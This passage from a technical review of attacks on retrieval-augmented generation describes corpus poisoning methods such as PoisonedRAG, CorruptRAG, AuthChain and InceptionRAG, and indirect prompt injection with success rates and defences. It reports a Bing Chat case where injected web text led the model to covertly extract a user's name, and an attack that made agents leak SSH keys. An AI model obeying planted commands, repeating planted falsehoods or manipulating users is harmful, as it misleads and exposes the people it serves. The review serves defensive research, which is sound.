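One part of the passage, S, gets it into the top-k retrieved results, and the other part, I, contains the false content. A language model writes I as a paragraph of about 30 words that supports the attacker's answer. The attacker then gives a model the question with I as its only context, and generates a new paragraph if the model doesn't give the attacker's answer. This took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per passage.

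An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself as S, since no text resembles the question more closely. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can start from the question and swap words to raise the similarity score further, which leaves a string of half-garbled words at the front of the passage.

Some tests left out one of the two parts of the planted passage. On Natural Questions, passages that contained only the question reached the top five almost every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer to 3% of questions. When the passages contained only the false paragraph, about half of them reached the top five, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one article, the false paragraph alone succeeded every time. HotpotQA questions tend to name several people or places, so a paragraph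 about them probably matches well without including the question.

### What a 97% success rate means

Zou and colleagues picked 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five false passages per question in the dataset's corpus. The Natural Questions and HotpotQA corpora contain 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and the MS-MARCO corpus contains 8.8 million from web pages. The retriever returned five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, an attacker who knew nothing about the retriever succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

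A larger corpus gave no protection. On a Wikipedia copy with 21 million passages, the same attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. A planted passage competes only with the original passages closest to the question, and there may be few of these even in a large corpus.

However, the setup favours the attacker because it plants as many passages as the retriever returns. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were false, so the generator received almost no honest evidence. This violates Xiang and colleagues' condition that honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages among the five retrieved, which better shows how the generator handles conflicting evidence.

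| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage succeeded about half the time, and two succeeded on roughly two thirds to three quarters of questions, even though they were still in the minority. But not all of the other passages supported the right answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 Natural Questions queries without any attack and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. A single false passage may therefore appear alongside only one or two true ones, with the rest irrelevant.

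PoisonedRAG also worked against designs that check the passages they retrieve. It succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions with Self-RAG and 74% to 78% with Corrective RAG, which fits the concern that relevance checks let well-written false passages through. It succeeded less often, on 52% to 72% of questions, against an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching. The agent writes its own search queries, which passages tailored to the user's question may match less well.

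Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the attack. Of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% retrieved a planted passage, and none of the answers changed. The attack failed on some targeted questions, in part because the model that wrote the false paragraph included the true answer, for example by setting the false claim in an alternate universe. A generator could then repeat the attacker's answer while explaining that it was untrue. Checking the answers by hand lowered the measured success rate with GPT-4 on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%.

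### Four simple defences

Zou and colleagues tried four defences that take little compute. In the first, a language model rewords the question before retrieval, so that the copy of the question in the planted passage no longer matches it exactly. The attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Embeddings represent meaning more than wording, so the planted passages still ranked high.

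Removing duplicate passages had no effect, because the language model wrote each false passage separately and no two were identical. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped by reducing the planted ones to about a tenth of the context, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The longer context also takes more computation to process.

A perplexity filter removes surprising text, on the assumption that malicious text reads unnaturally. It could not catch most of the planted passages without also discarding many genuine ones. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the filter's detection scores as 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so the planted passages usually looked more natural than the genuine ones. The result needs some caution because cl100k_base, the tool that Zou and colleagues name for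 the calculation, is a tokenizer. It splits text into tokens but doesn't assign them probabilities, so it can't measure perplexity by itself.

### One passage instead of five

Planting five passages for every question takes effort and gives defenders more to detect. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one passage per question, its success rate fell to 52% to 83%, depending on the dataset and model. Their own one-passage attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84% to 98% of the time in the same tests.

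CorruptRAG uses the attacker's knowledge of the correct answer. Its planted passage mentions that answer, calls it outdated and presents the false one as the latest information. This discredits every genuine passage that gives the correct answer, however many there are, which may explain why the attack succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. GRAGPoison and KEPo plant similar forged updates in graphs.

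A second version of the attack has a language model rewrite the passage as coherent prose, so that it also affects related questions. Both versions got past the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested. A strengthened version of the defence that retrieves more passages cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. A language model that screened passages for injections caught 95% of injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages. It also wrongly flagged 20% of clean passages, so it was more likely to remove a clean passage than a CorruptRAG one.

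Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that CorruptRAG is not a form of injection. They are partly right, since the passage contains no command. But it does contain guidance on how the generator should treat the other passages, which ordinary evidence seldom does. CorruptRAG therefore falls between a planted falsehood and an instruction, and a defence built for only one of these may miss it.

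*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents a different way to plant a single false passage, called AuthChain. Generators tend to give answers that several passages repeat or that match their parametric knowledge, which puts a single false passage at a disadvantage. AuthChain first identifies the entities in the question and the relations between them. A language model then revises the false passage until it covers them all. For a question with several steps, the result reads as a complete chain of evidence, while each genuine passage may cover only one step. Finally, the attacker adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

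AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions, averaged over six models. Those rates were 22 to 37 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's with one passage. AuthChain wasn't compared directly with CorruptRAG, and the two were tested on different sets of models, so we can't tell from these rates which attack is stronger.

AuthChain doesn't copy the question, and its text looks more natural. Its average perplexity, measured with the small language model GPT-2, was 33, compared with 70 for PoisonedRAG. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) puts typical web text at 20 to 40 and technical documentation at 50 to 80. In a collection of news stories, a strict perplexity filter might therefore catch some PoisonedRAG passages, but AuthChain's would be hard to catch.

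In the painkiller case, an attacker's page that gives 8 grams and falsely cites a medicines regulator could look better sourced than the specialist society's page that gives 3 grams. The generator cannot check that citation from the passage alone.

### Questions the attacker hasn't seen

The experiments described so far fix the target questions in advance, but PoisonedRAG still mostly worked when those questions were reworded. An attacker therefore needs to anticipate that someone will ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller, but not the words they will use. Covering a wide range of questions is harder, because planting separate passages for each one takes a lot of work.

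*UniC-RAG* (2025) instead uses a small set of passages to affect many questions at once. Xu and colleagues sort varied questions into clusters and optimise the passages jointly for retrieval and for their effect on the answer. In their evaluation, the attack compromised a large set of queries and outperformed earlier attacks. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact questions users will ask, but still needs a sample of similar ones.

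Passages planted to affect many questions may also be easier to detect. A document retrieved for many unrelated questions would stand out in a retrieval log, while a PoisonedRAG passage is retrieved almost only for its target question. However, in the survey by Xu and colleagues, only 2 of the 56 defence papers protect against broader attacks, which aim at unknown future questions or at records the attacker doesn't know in advance. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 describe such attacks.

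### Slanted opinions and refusals

Success is easy to count when questions have short factual answers, but many of the questions people ask don't. Experiments with one correct answer per question also can't test whether a defence would delete an honest minority view along with the falsehoods.

*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) targets opinions across a whole controversial topic. The attacker uses a publicly available ranking model to find text that makes chosen documents rank higher for questions on the topic, so that the answers lean towards the attacker's side. Across four subject areas, the attack produced an average stance variation of 0.5, which measures how far the answers' stance moved and can't be compared with a share of questions answered wrongly. The defences the paper tested were inadequate.

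*FlippedRAG* (2025) shows that a similar attack can work on a system whose components are hidden. The attacker sends queries to the system, trains an imitation of its retriever on the results, and uses the imitation to prepare the documents.

A document can be slanted without containing a false statement, so fact-checking may find nothing to remove. Presenting each position neutrally, as Cattan and colleagues recommend for real disagreements, doesn't solve the problem either, because the system can present only the positions it retrieved, and the attacker has influenced which ones it retrieved.

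Attackers can also plant blocker documents, introduced in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), which make a system refuse to answer a question it could otherwise answer. The paper counts a question as jammed if the system answers it before the blocker enters the corpus but not afterwards. To make the jamming part of a blocker, the attacker starts with 50 meaningless tokens and repeatedly changes them, checking the target system's responses, until the system replies that it doesn't know. This took 160 rounds on average. The attacker therefore needs much more access than PoisonedRAG requires, although nothing in the document has to be plausible to a human reader.

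Blockers, which are passages planted to stop a system from answering, are a particular problem for designs that treat refusal as the safe outcome. The citation checker in He's thesis kept many false answers from users by refusing most poisoned questions. Many of those refusals would have been successes for an attacker using blockers.

### A falsehood split across two passages

Many filters check each passage separately for a suspicious answer to the question. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CorruptRAG's) splits the false claim across passages so that none contains all of it. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the system to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. One planted passage states that Argentina won at the 2016 Olympics. Another states that the 2018 World Cup had the same winner as the 2016 Olympics. A generator that reads both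 can infer the false answer.

The model might still rely on the genuine passages naming France, so the attacker ends the planted passages with text that makes them seem more authoritative and helps the model connect them. The attacker must query the model repeatedly to find effective endings, but doesn't need access to its parameters.

On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues tested the InceptionRAG attack against a filter that looks for passages with an abnormal influence on the model's attention. The attack got past the filter 90.4% of the time and produced the false answer to 72.3% of questions. The best results for earlier attacks were 51.6% and 16.7%. Success remained high even when genuine passages outnumbered the planted ones four to one. In tests of models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, larger models were more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger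 reasoning, since a model has to combine the two passages for the attack to work. Better models may therefore not solve this problem by themselves.

The passages are somewhat conspicuous. The claim connecting the two tournaments is false and easy to check. The attacker also puts the user's question at the top of each passage as a subject line, to make the passage more likely to be retrieved. A filter that looked for copied questions might catch passages that the attention-based filter missed.

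The proposed defence, HODOR, keeps the documents isolated so that the model can't combine the planted pieces. Filtering passages separately and then giving the remaining ones to the generator together leaves the attack intact. Isolation probably has a drawback, because correct answers to multi-step questions also depend on combining passages, and a system that never does so may fail on them.

### The same attack in different corpora

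Thornton's *Semantic Chameleon* compares poisoning in two corpora: 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a specialist forum, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from a fact-checking dataset called FEVER. Each attack uses two documents. The "sleeper" mostly discusses legitimate security topics but contains phrases that link it to the "trigger", which gives harmful advice, such as how to disable a login check. An attack counts as an overall success only if both documents reach the top-k results for the target query and appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

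In a pilot with nine attacks per corpus, both documents reached the top ten every time on Wikipedia, but they never stayed hidden. On the security forum, they stayed hidden in six attacks and both reached the top ten in four, and one attack met both conditions. Thornton attributes the difference to vocabulary. Few Wikipedia articles use security terms, so the planted documents match almost any query that touches on security. On the forum, many honest posts use the same terms, which helps the planted documents stay hidden but makes it harder for them to reach the top ten.

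Thornton reports a 0% success rate on Wikipedia, but that figure depends on the requirement that the attack stay hidden. In 25 further attacks on a sample of 2,000 articles, both documents reached the top five every time, so an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would have got past the retriever in every case.

The study also tested hybrid retrieval, the mix of embedding and keyword search that most systems now use:

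score(q, d) = α · v(q, d) + (1 − α) · b(q, d)

Here v is the embedding similarity between query q and document d, b is the keyword score, and α sets the balance between them. The software scales both scores to between 0 and 1 for each query. On the security forum, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) with embedding search alone, and in none with hybrid search. When the attacker optimised the documents for both kinds of search, the rate rose to between 20% and 44%.

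Hybrid retrieval made no difference on Wikipedia, where both documents still reached the top five every time. Its success on the forum probably also depended on the attack, because Thornton's attacker adjusts words to suit an embedding model, which doesn't necessarily improve the keyword match. The result therefore doesn't show that hybrid retrieval would stop PoisonedRAG, which copies the question's wording.

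For detection, Thornton proposes comparing how often a document appears for different kinds of query:

QPD(d) = f_s(d) / (f_s(d) + f_b(d))

where f_s is how often sensitive queries retrieve the document and f_b is how often harmless ones do. A value near 1 suggests a document aimed at sensitive queries. Thornton found this signal more consistent across the two corpora than properties of the text itself. An honest page on a narrow security topic could also score near 1, however, so a high value is a reason to investigate rather than to delete.

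These are small experiments by one independent researcher, and the sample of 2,000 articles may make retrieval easier than in a full corpus. They still show why a detection rate measured on Wikipedia can't be assumed to hold for a company's technical manuals. In a case study on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor, documents optimised for other corpora never appeared in the search results, while those optimised with the vendor's own embedding model ranked first or second.

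### Older models, newer models and access to the corpus

The best-known success rates come from models that most products no longer use.

| Attack | Models tested | Planted passages per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna | 5 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 84–98% |
| AuthChain | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 78–87% on average |
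| PoisonedRAG passages reused by Mohanty and colleagues | A panel of Claude, Mistral and Llama models | 5 | 79% |
| Semantic Chameleon | GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 47–93% |

The first three rows show how the attacks work, but not how often they would succeed today. Mohanty and colleagues tested an older attack on newer systems by running the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, unchanged and without any defence, on the full corpus with a different retriever and different models. The success rate fell from 97% to 79%. An attacker who rewrote the passages for the new system might do better, so 79% is probably not the maximum.

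Thornton's test includes the most recent models, although their makers have since released newer ones. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4. The planted documents went directly into the prompt, so these rates don't reflect the difficulty of getting them retrieved. The scenarios involved requests such as bypassing a company's login system, which safety training teaches models to refuse. Models have no such reason to refuse a question about a painkiller or a date, so GPT-5.3's relative resistance may not extend to ordinary false facts.

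The newer tests still assume that the attacker can write to the corpus. Researchers usually insert their passages directly, whereas a real attacker's edit to Wikipedia has to survive until the system copies the page, and a new website has to rank well enough for a search engine to return it. The published success rates apply only once a passage has got that far. If an attack works 80% of the time once its passage is in the corpus, but only one attempt in ten gets in, each attempt has an 8% chance of success. That rate may be low enough for a company that controls who can add documents, but on the open web an attacker can easily keep trying.

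## Experiments with instructions hidden in retrieved text

Unlike a planted falsehood, which the generator must treat as true, an injection works if the generator follows it as a command. Experiments on injection therefore separately measure how often the system retrieves a command and how often the generator follows one that is already in its prompt.

### Why the generator obeys documents

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A database program, for example, can store a customer's name as a value and never run it as code. A language model has no such separation because it receives the whole prompt as one text. Chat formats label the parts of a prompt, but the labels are more text that the model has learned to interpret, and no software enforces them.

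Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks with hidden instructions on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on their own test applications. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but it followed similar prompts on a web page. The injected text could be in an HTML comment, which visitors wouldn't see, and its effect usually lasted for the rest of the conversation. One injected instruction was to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, with no method specified. The model made small talk about work, then offered a link with the name encoded in it.

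Other demonstrations changed the answers themselves. Injected instructions made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results. When the injected text described a conservative or liberal user, Bing Chat slanted its answers on political topics that the text had not mentioned. Such an injection could undo any careful handling of conflicting sources, since the system may retrieve both sides and report only one.

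These demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not report success rates. They also found that injections in code comments could influence a programming assistant but lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists three reasons why injection through retrieval is worse than an attack typed by a user. The command bypasses checks on the user's message. The model often treats retrieved text as reliable because the system supplied it. One document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

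### How often models obey

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for these attacks. Its five tasks are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising news articles. It has 250 attacker instructions, five for each of 30 types of text attack and 20 types of code attack. Some instructions have nothing to do with the task, some alter the answer, and others pursue a specific harm such as promoting a scam. The test set inserts half of the instructions at the beginning, middle or end of the external text, which gives 86,250 prompts.

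All 25 models obeyed some of the commands. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 11.8%, but it was 31.0% for GPT-4 and 26.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable. The correlation between a model's ASR and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was 0.64. This may be because weaker models are unable to carry out some of the commands. The trend has clear exceptions, such as WizardLM-70B, which had the third-highest rating but an ASR of only 8.0%.

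Commands also worked best when they came at the end of the external text. Summarisation had an average ASR of 19.7%, compared with 6% to 8% for questions about emails, web pages and tables. Yi and colleagues point out that the summarisation prompt ended with the external text, while the other three ended with the user's question. A RAG system that puts the question after the passages may therefore be somewhat safer than one that puts it first.

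From these results, Yi and colleagues conjecture that the root causes of injection are that models can't reliably tell information from instructions and haven't learned not to follow instructions in external text. The first cause would call for a clearer boundary in the prompt, and the second for a reminder or training.

BIPIA's rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve against the same models. *SoK* (2026), a review that classifies injection attacks, describes BIPIA's injected sentences as plain commands with nothing added to make them persuasive. But BIPIA places every command directly in the prompt, so its rates don't account for the difficulty of getting a document retrieved.

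### Getting the command retrieved

In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tested whole applications, from splitting the documents to writing the answer. They built a question-answering program with the popular LangChain toolkit and gave it 119 questions, a genuine document for each, and 3,000 unrelated documents. They then added one malicious document per question. They present the work as a study of injection, but the malicious documents state a false answer and contain no command, so this report treats the attack as corpus poisoning. The results still show how much the rest of the pipeline weakens an attack delivered through retrieved text.

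With no attack, the default system answered 74.8% of questions correctly. A malicious document with no special wording produced the false answer on 19.3% of questions, and an answer containing both the true and the false version on another 18.5%. Copying the question into the document just before the false claim raised these figures to 38.7% and 19.3%. Copying it at the top of the document produced the false answer on only 23.5% of questions, because chunking can separate the question from the claim. Most of the better attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, not far below PoisonedRAG's 44% to 54% with one planted passage among five.

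Changing the system's settings did little to stop the attacks. De Stefano and colleagues varied ten settings, including chunk size, the number of chunks retrieved and the choice of model, and then combined the most promising values. The combined system gave more correct answers and fewer mixed ones, but the attacks still produced false answers to between 17% and 43% of questions. One reranker made the attacks less successful, but it also halved accuracy when there was no attack. Adding genuine documents helped more. In a smaller test with six planted documents per question, the attacks' success rate fell from about 60% with one genuine document to about 45% with four.

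Those planted documents were about the user's question, which made them likely to be retrieved. A command to send files to a stranger resembles hardly any user's question, so the retriever is unlikely to return it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified malicious text in 11 standard document collections, and the retriever never returned it for a natural question. Earlier studies had mostly avoided this problem by placing the command in the prompt or having the user ask for the latest email.

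Chang and colleagues overcame this barrier by attaching a short string to the command, chosen to make the whole text resemble an expected question. The attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need to know its parameters or the contents of the corpus. With the string attached, retrieval succeeded almost every time across the 11 collections and eight embedding models. In one test, a user asked a group of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic. A single malicious email made them send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to servers, in about 80% of trials.

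Retrieval therefore stops careless injections, but it doesn't reliably stop an attacker who can guess the topic of a question. In the painkiller case, the attacker doesn't need a special string. Passage 10 is a comment under a genuine article about the drug. If the system stores the comment in the same chunk as part of the article, the article's text will get the comment retrieved too.

### Newer models

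BIPIA's results come from 2023 models, so GPT-4's 31% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for a current product. The closest repetition with later models is *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which took its commands from BIPIA's text attacks. It tested two small models released in 2025, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 104 prompts with a malicious page among the sources. Even with no defence, the researchers confirmed no case of either model carrying out a command, but four cases per model remained unclear.

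That is a much better result than the 10% to 13% BIPIA reported for small models such as Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, but the tests differ in ways that favour the newer models. Zhou and colleagues left out commands involving malware, fraud and propaganda. They cut each source to 450 characters and required answers in a fixed format. They also counted an attack only if the output visibly carried out the command, which ruled out five outputs that first looked like successes but lacked the cipher the command had asked for. Some of the apparent resistance may be a lack of skill, since the two models answered only 38% to 52% of the clean questions correctly.

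Other recent results vary. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a study by Khodayari and colleagues of injections found on real web pages, in which smaller models complied with plain-text versions up to 8% of the time. The 80% rate with GPT-4o comes from an attack designed for one workflow. The commands, the tools available to the model and the scoring seem to matter at least as much as the model's age.

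### Marking retrieved text as data

The simplest defences change only the prompt. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on agents, describes three. Delimiters are symbols placed around the external text. An instructional warning is an instruction to ignore commands inside that text. A "sandwich" repeats the user's task after the external text, so the model reads a legitimate request last.

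Yi and colleagues tested two ways of making the boundary clearer, each with a reminder not to obey the external text. One put the external text in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request in the current turn. The other showed the model examples in which the answer ignored an injection. The table gives GPT-4's ASR on each task.

| Task | No defence | Worked examples | Separate turns |
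|---|---|---|---|
| Email questions | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Web questions | 27.9% | 23.8% | 25.9% |
| Table questions | 34.7% | 32.4% | 29.7% |
| Summarisation | 39.2% | 30.8% | 18.1% |
| Code questions | 28.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| All tasks | 31.0% | 24.1% | 20.6% |

The overall reduction looks useful but varies by task and model. Both methods nearly eliminated the code attacks, and separate turns also halved the ASR for summarisation. On web questions, the task most like RAG, separate turns reduced the ASR by only two percentage points. Worked examples raised Vicuna-13B's overall ASR slightly, from 15.3% to 16.6%.

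Removing the clearer boundary did more harm than removing the reminder, which suggests that showing the model where the external text begins and ends matters more than warning it. A prompt still can't enforce that boundary, because an attacker who knows the delimiters can imitate them.

### Training a model to ignore embedded commands

Developers who can change a model's parameters can train it to distinguish external text from the rest of the prompt. Yi and colleagues added two tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of external text. They then trained the model on prompts that contained injections, paired with answers that did not follow the injected instructions. With answers written by GPT-4, training cut the attack success rate from 12.4% to 0.5% for Vicuna-7B and from 15.3% to 0.5% for Vicuna-13B.

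The effect on ordinary ability depended on the model and the training answers. Vicuna-7B kept its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of ten, but Vicuna-13B's score fell from 5.2 to 4.6. Training Vicuna-13B on the short reference answers from the original datasets lowered its score to 1.7. A developer who checked only the ASR would have missed this loss.

The near-zero rates also depended on the test. *StruQ* (2024), which proposes another training method, reports an ASR of 7% for the BIPIA defence on a BIPIA test and 54% on one of its own. The second test used a style of attack that the BIPIA training had not covered. The injected commands in BIPIA's training data also differ in style from the legitimate instructions, so a model could learn to ignore commands written in that style rather than all commands in retrieved text.

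StruQ takes the instructions the model should follow and those it should ignore from the same source, so the model can tell them apart only by position. It also puts a program in front of the model to stop attackers from forging the delimiters. Ordinary code therefore enforces part of the boundary between instructions and data, which addresses a weakness of prompt-based marking.

### Detecting commands before the generator reads them

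A detector examines retrieved text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. But legitimate documents often contain instructions too. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news story. Rai therefore trained a small model, with about 0.5 billion parameters, to read the user's question and the retrieved text together. A larger model generated 5,233 examples for training and testing, and a second large model checked the labels.

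Rai also built 120 pairs of passages in which the same sentence is harmless in one and malicious in the other. A detector gets a pair right only if it labels both passages correctly.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
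| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard, a detector that Meta built for this purpose, caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless text. In a RAG system, that would remove much of the evidence along with the injections. Rai's detector did far better, but the same process generated its training and test data, and some attack phrases appear in both, so the comparison favours it over detectors that had never seen this material. Hiding the question from Rai's detector made little difference on the ordinary test set, where it still caught 98.7% of attacks, because most of the malicious passages were recognisable without the question.

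Other detectors examine the language model's internal state instead of the text. TaskTracker compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, before and after it reads the external text. A large shift suggests that the model has taken on a new task. Instruct-Detector and PIShield also look for traces of an instruction in the model's internal state. These methods may catch a reworded command that a text filter misses, because the rewording may not change how the model processes it. But they need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

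SearchInject combines detection with signs of search manipulation. It gives each page d returned for a query q a risk score:

s(q, d) = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here r is the page's relevance to the query, a measures tricks such as stuffing the title with search terms, and i is the likelihood that the page contains an instruction. The weights β and the constant b are learned in training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let the effects of a and i depend on r. The system withholds any page that scores above 0.974 and moves the next page up.

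Zhou and colleagues tested this on 300 queries about scientific claims, with four kinds of malicious page per query. With keyword search, the share of malicious pages that reached the top ten fell from 94% to 16%. The filter wrongly withheld about 0.6% of clean results, and search quality hardly changed. Commands that resembled ordinary questions were the hardest to stop. With mixed keyword and semantic search, half of the malicious pages containing a request for sentiment analysis still got past the filter.

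### Limiting what retrieved text can trigger

Another approach is to assume that some commands will get through and restrict what they can do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary code then checks each action against rules about where its data came from. In the email attack by Chang and colleagues, such a system could refuse to run a script because the command came from an email, not the user.

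This kind of protection doesn't depend on recognising the command, so clever wording helps the attacker less. But it mainly protects actions, and many RAG systems only output text. In the painkiller case, passage 10 contains a command to name an online pharmacy in the answer. The second model could follow it and pass the name on without using any tool. Answering from each passage separately and then combining the answers would at least keep the command separate from the other nine passages. However, this can reduce accuracy. In Rag 'n Roll, LangChain's version answered only about 20% of questions correctly before any attack.

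Few of these defences have been tested against an adaptive attacker. Neither Rai nor Zhou and colleagues ran such a test, and Zhou and colleagues fixed all their malicious pages in advance. Chang and colleagues adapted their attack to several existing defences and reliably got past them, although that test concerned keeping malicious text out of the retrieved results. The 54% result for the BIPIA defence is also concerning, because it took only an unfamiliar style of attack and no knowledge of the defence.

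### A perfect injection defence and a false dose

In the painkiller case, a defence that stops every command would remove passage 10 or make the generator ignore it, and the pharmacy would disappear from the answer. Passages 8 and 9 would still give the limit as 8 grams. They contain no commands for a detector to find, and a model trained to treat retrieved text as data will treat the false dose that way too.

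Rai's detector caught only 2 of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG (0.7%), compared with 99.4% of the injections in his own test. Keyword rules caught none of the false passages. The same small model without the special training flagged 14.3% of them, so training it to recognise commands seems to have made it less likely to flag other text. Rai concludes that a system exposed to planted falsehoods needs a separate check on facts.

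The test covers a single detector, but the detector that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried on CorruptRAG showed the same pattern. The training defences have a similar limit by design. Yi and colleagues trained their models to answer as if the command were not there, so the answer still relies on whatever the rest of the text claims. Xu and colleagues conclude more generally that neither detecting injections nor training the model prevents corpus poisoning by itself, and they call for controls on which documents enter the corpus.

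Injection defences should do less damage to honest disagreement than a filter that removes minority claims, because a plain statement that the limit is 3 grams contains no command. But medical advice is often phrased as an order. The specialist society might write "Do not take more than 3 grams a day, and disregard older leaflets that allow 4." A detector that reacts to such wording could delete this warning and keep the attacker's planted pages, which state the figure of 8 grams as plain fact. Rai's detector might avoid this mistake because it also takes the question as input, but he has not yet tested it on medical documents and warns that their many instructions could affect its results.

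## Experiments with sources that disagree

Honest sources often disagree, even without an attack. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions and compared a model's answers with and without them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exactly one of the two answers was right for 19.2% of the questions. In those cases, the answer based on search results was right 52.6% of the time, and the answer from the model's own knowledge was right 47.4% of the time. A system that always trusted the same side would therefore get about half of these conflicts wrong.

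Researchers have built several methods to settle conflicts between sources, but have tested them mostly on ordinary disagreement and simple errors, and rarely against an attacker.

### Why sources disagree

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. The first four examples below come from Cattan and colleagues, and the last is from the painkiller case.

| Cause | Example | Right response |
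|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The biggest airport is in Saudi Arabia by land area, but Atlanta's has the most passengers | Give both answers and explain what each one measures |
| Change over time | Pages from different years give different totals for visitors to the International Space Station | Give the latest total |
| Contested opinion | Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to have invented the sausage behind the hot dog | Set out both claims neutrally |
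| Honest error | A page gives the date of a television season's last episode as its release date | Leave out the wrong date |
| Deliberate falsehood | An attacker's websites give a painkiller limit of 8 grams | Leave out the figure and find out how the pages got in |

Always picking one answer would hide the debate about the hot dog, and reporting every answer would repeat the planted dose.

Cattan and colleagues classify both honest errors and deliberate falsehoods as misinformation, because the answer should omit both. But deliberate falsehoods can be harder to detect. Independent mistakes often differ from each other, so comparing sources may expose them. An attacker can plant several pages that agree and write them to pass whatever check the system applies.

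Retrieval can also create a conflict that isn't in the documents. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", Google's short extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates referred to different events in the company's history. Splitting documents into chunks can create the same kind of conflict.

### Can a model recognise the kind of conflict?

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS from 458 questions, with an average of nine search results each. Two annotators labelled each question separately and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. Of the questions, 115 had complementary answers, 115 had conflicting opinions, 62 had outdated information and only 5 had misinformation. The other 161 had no conflict. The team chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so these numbers don't show how common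 each kind is on the web.

Models often misidentified the kind of conflict, with accuracy ranging from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then measured how often a model's answer handled the conflict in the right way. They compared an ordinary prompt, one that had the model label the conflict first, and one that supplied the correct label. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode.

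| Kind of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model labels the conflict first | Correct label supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
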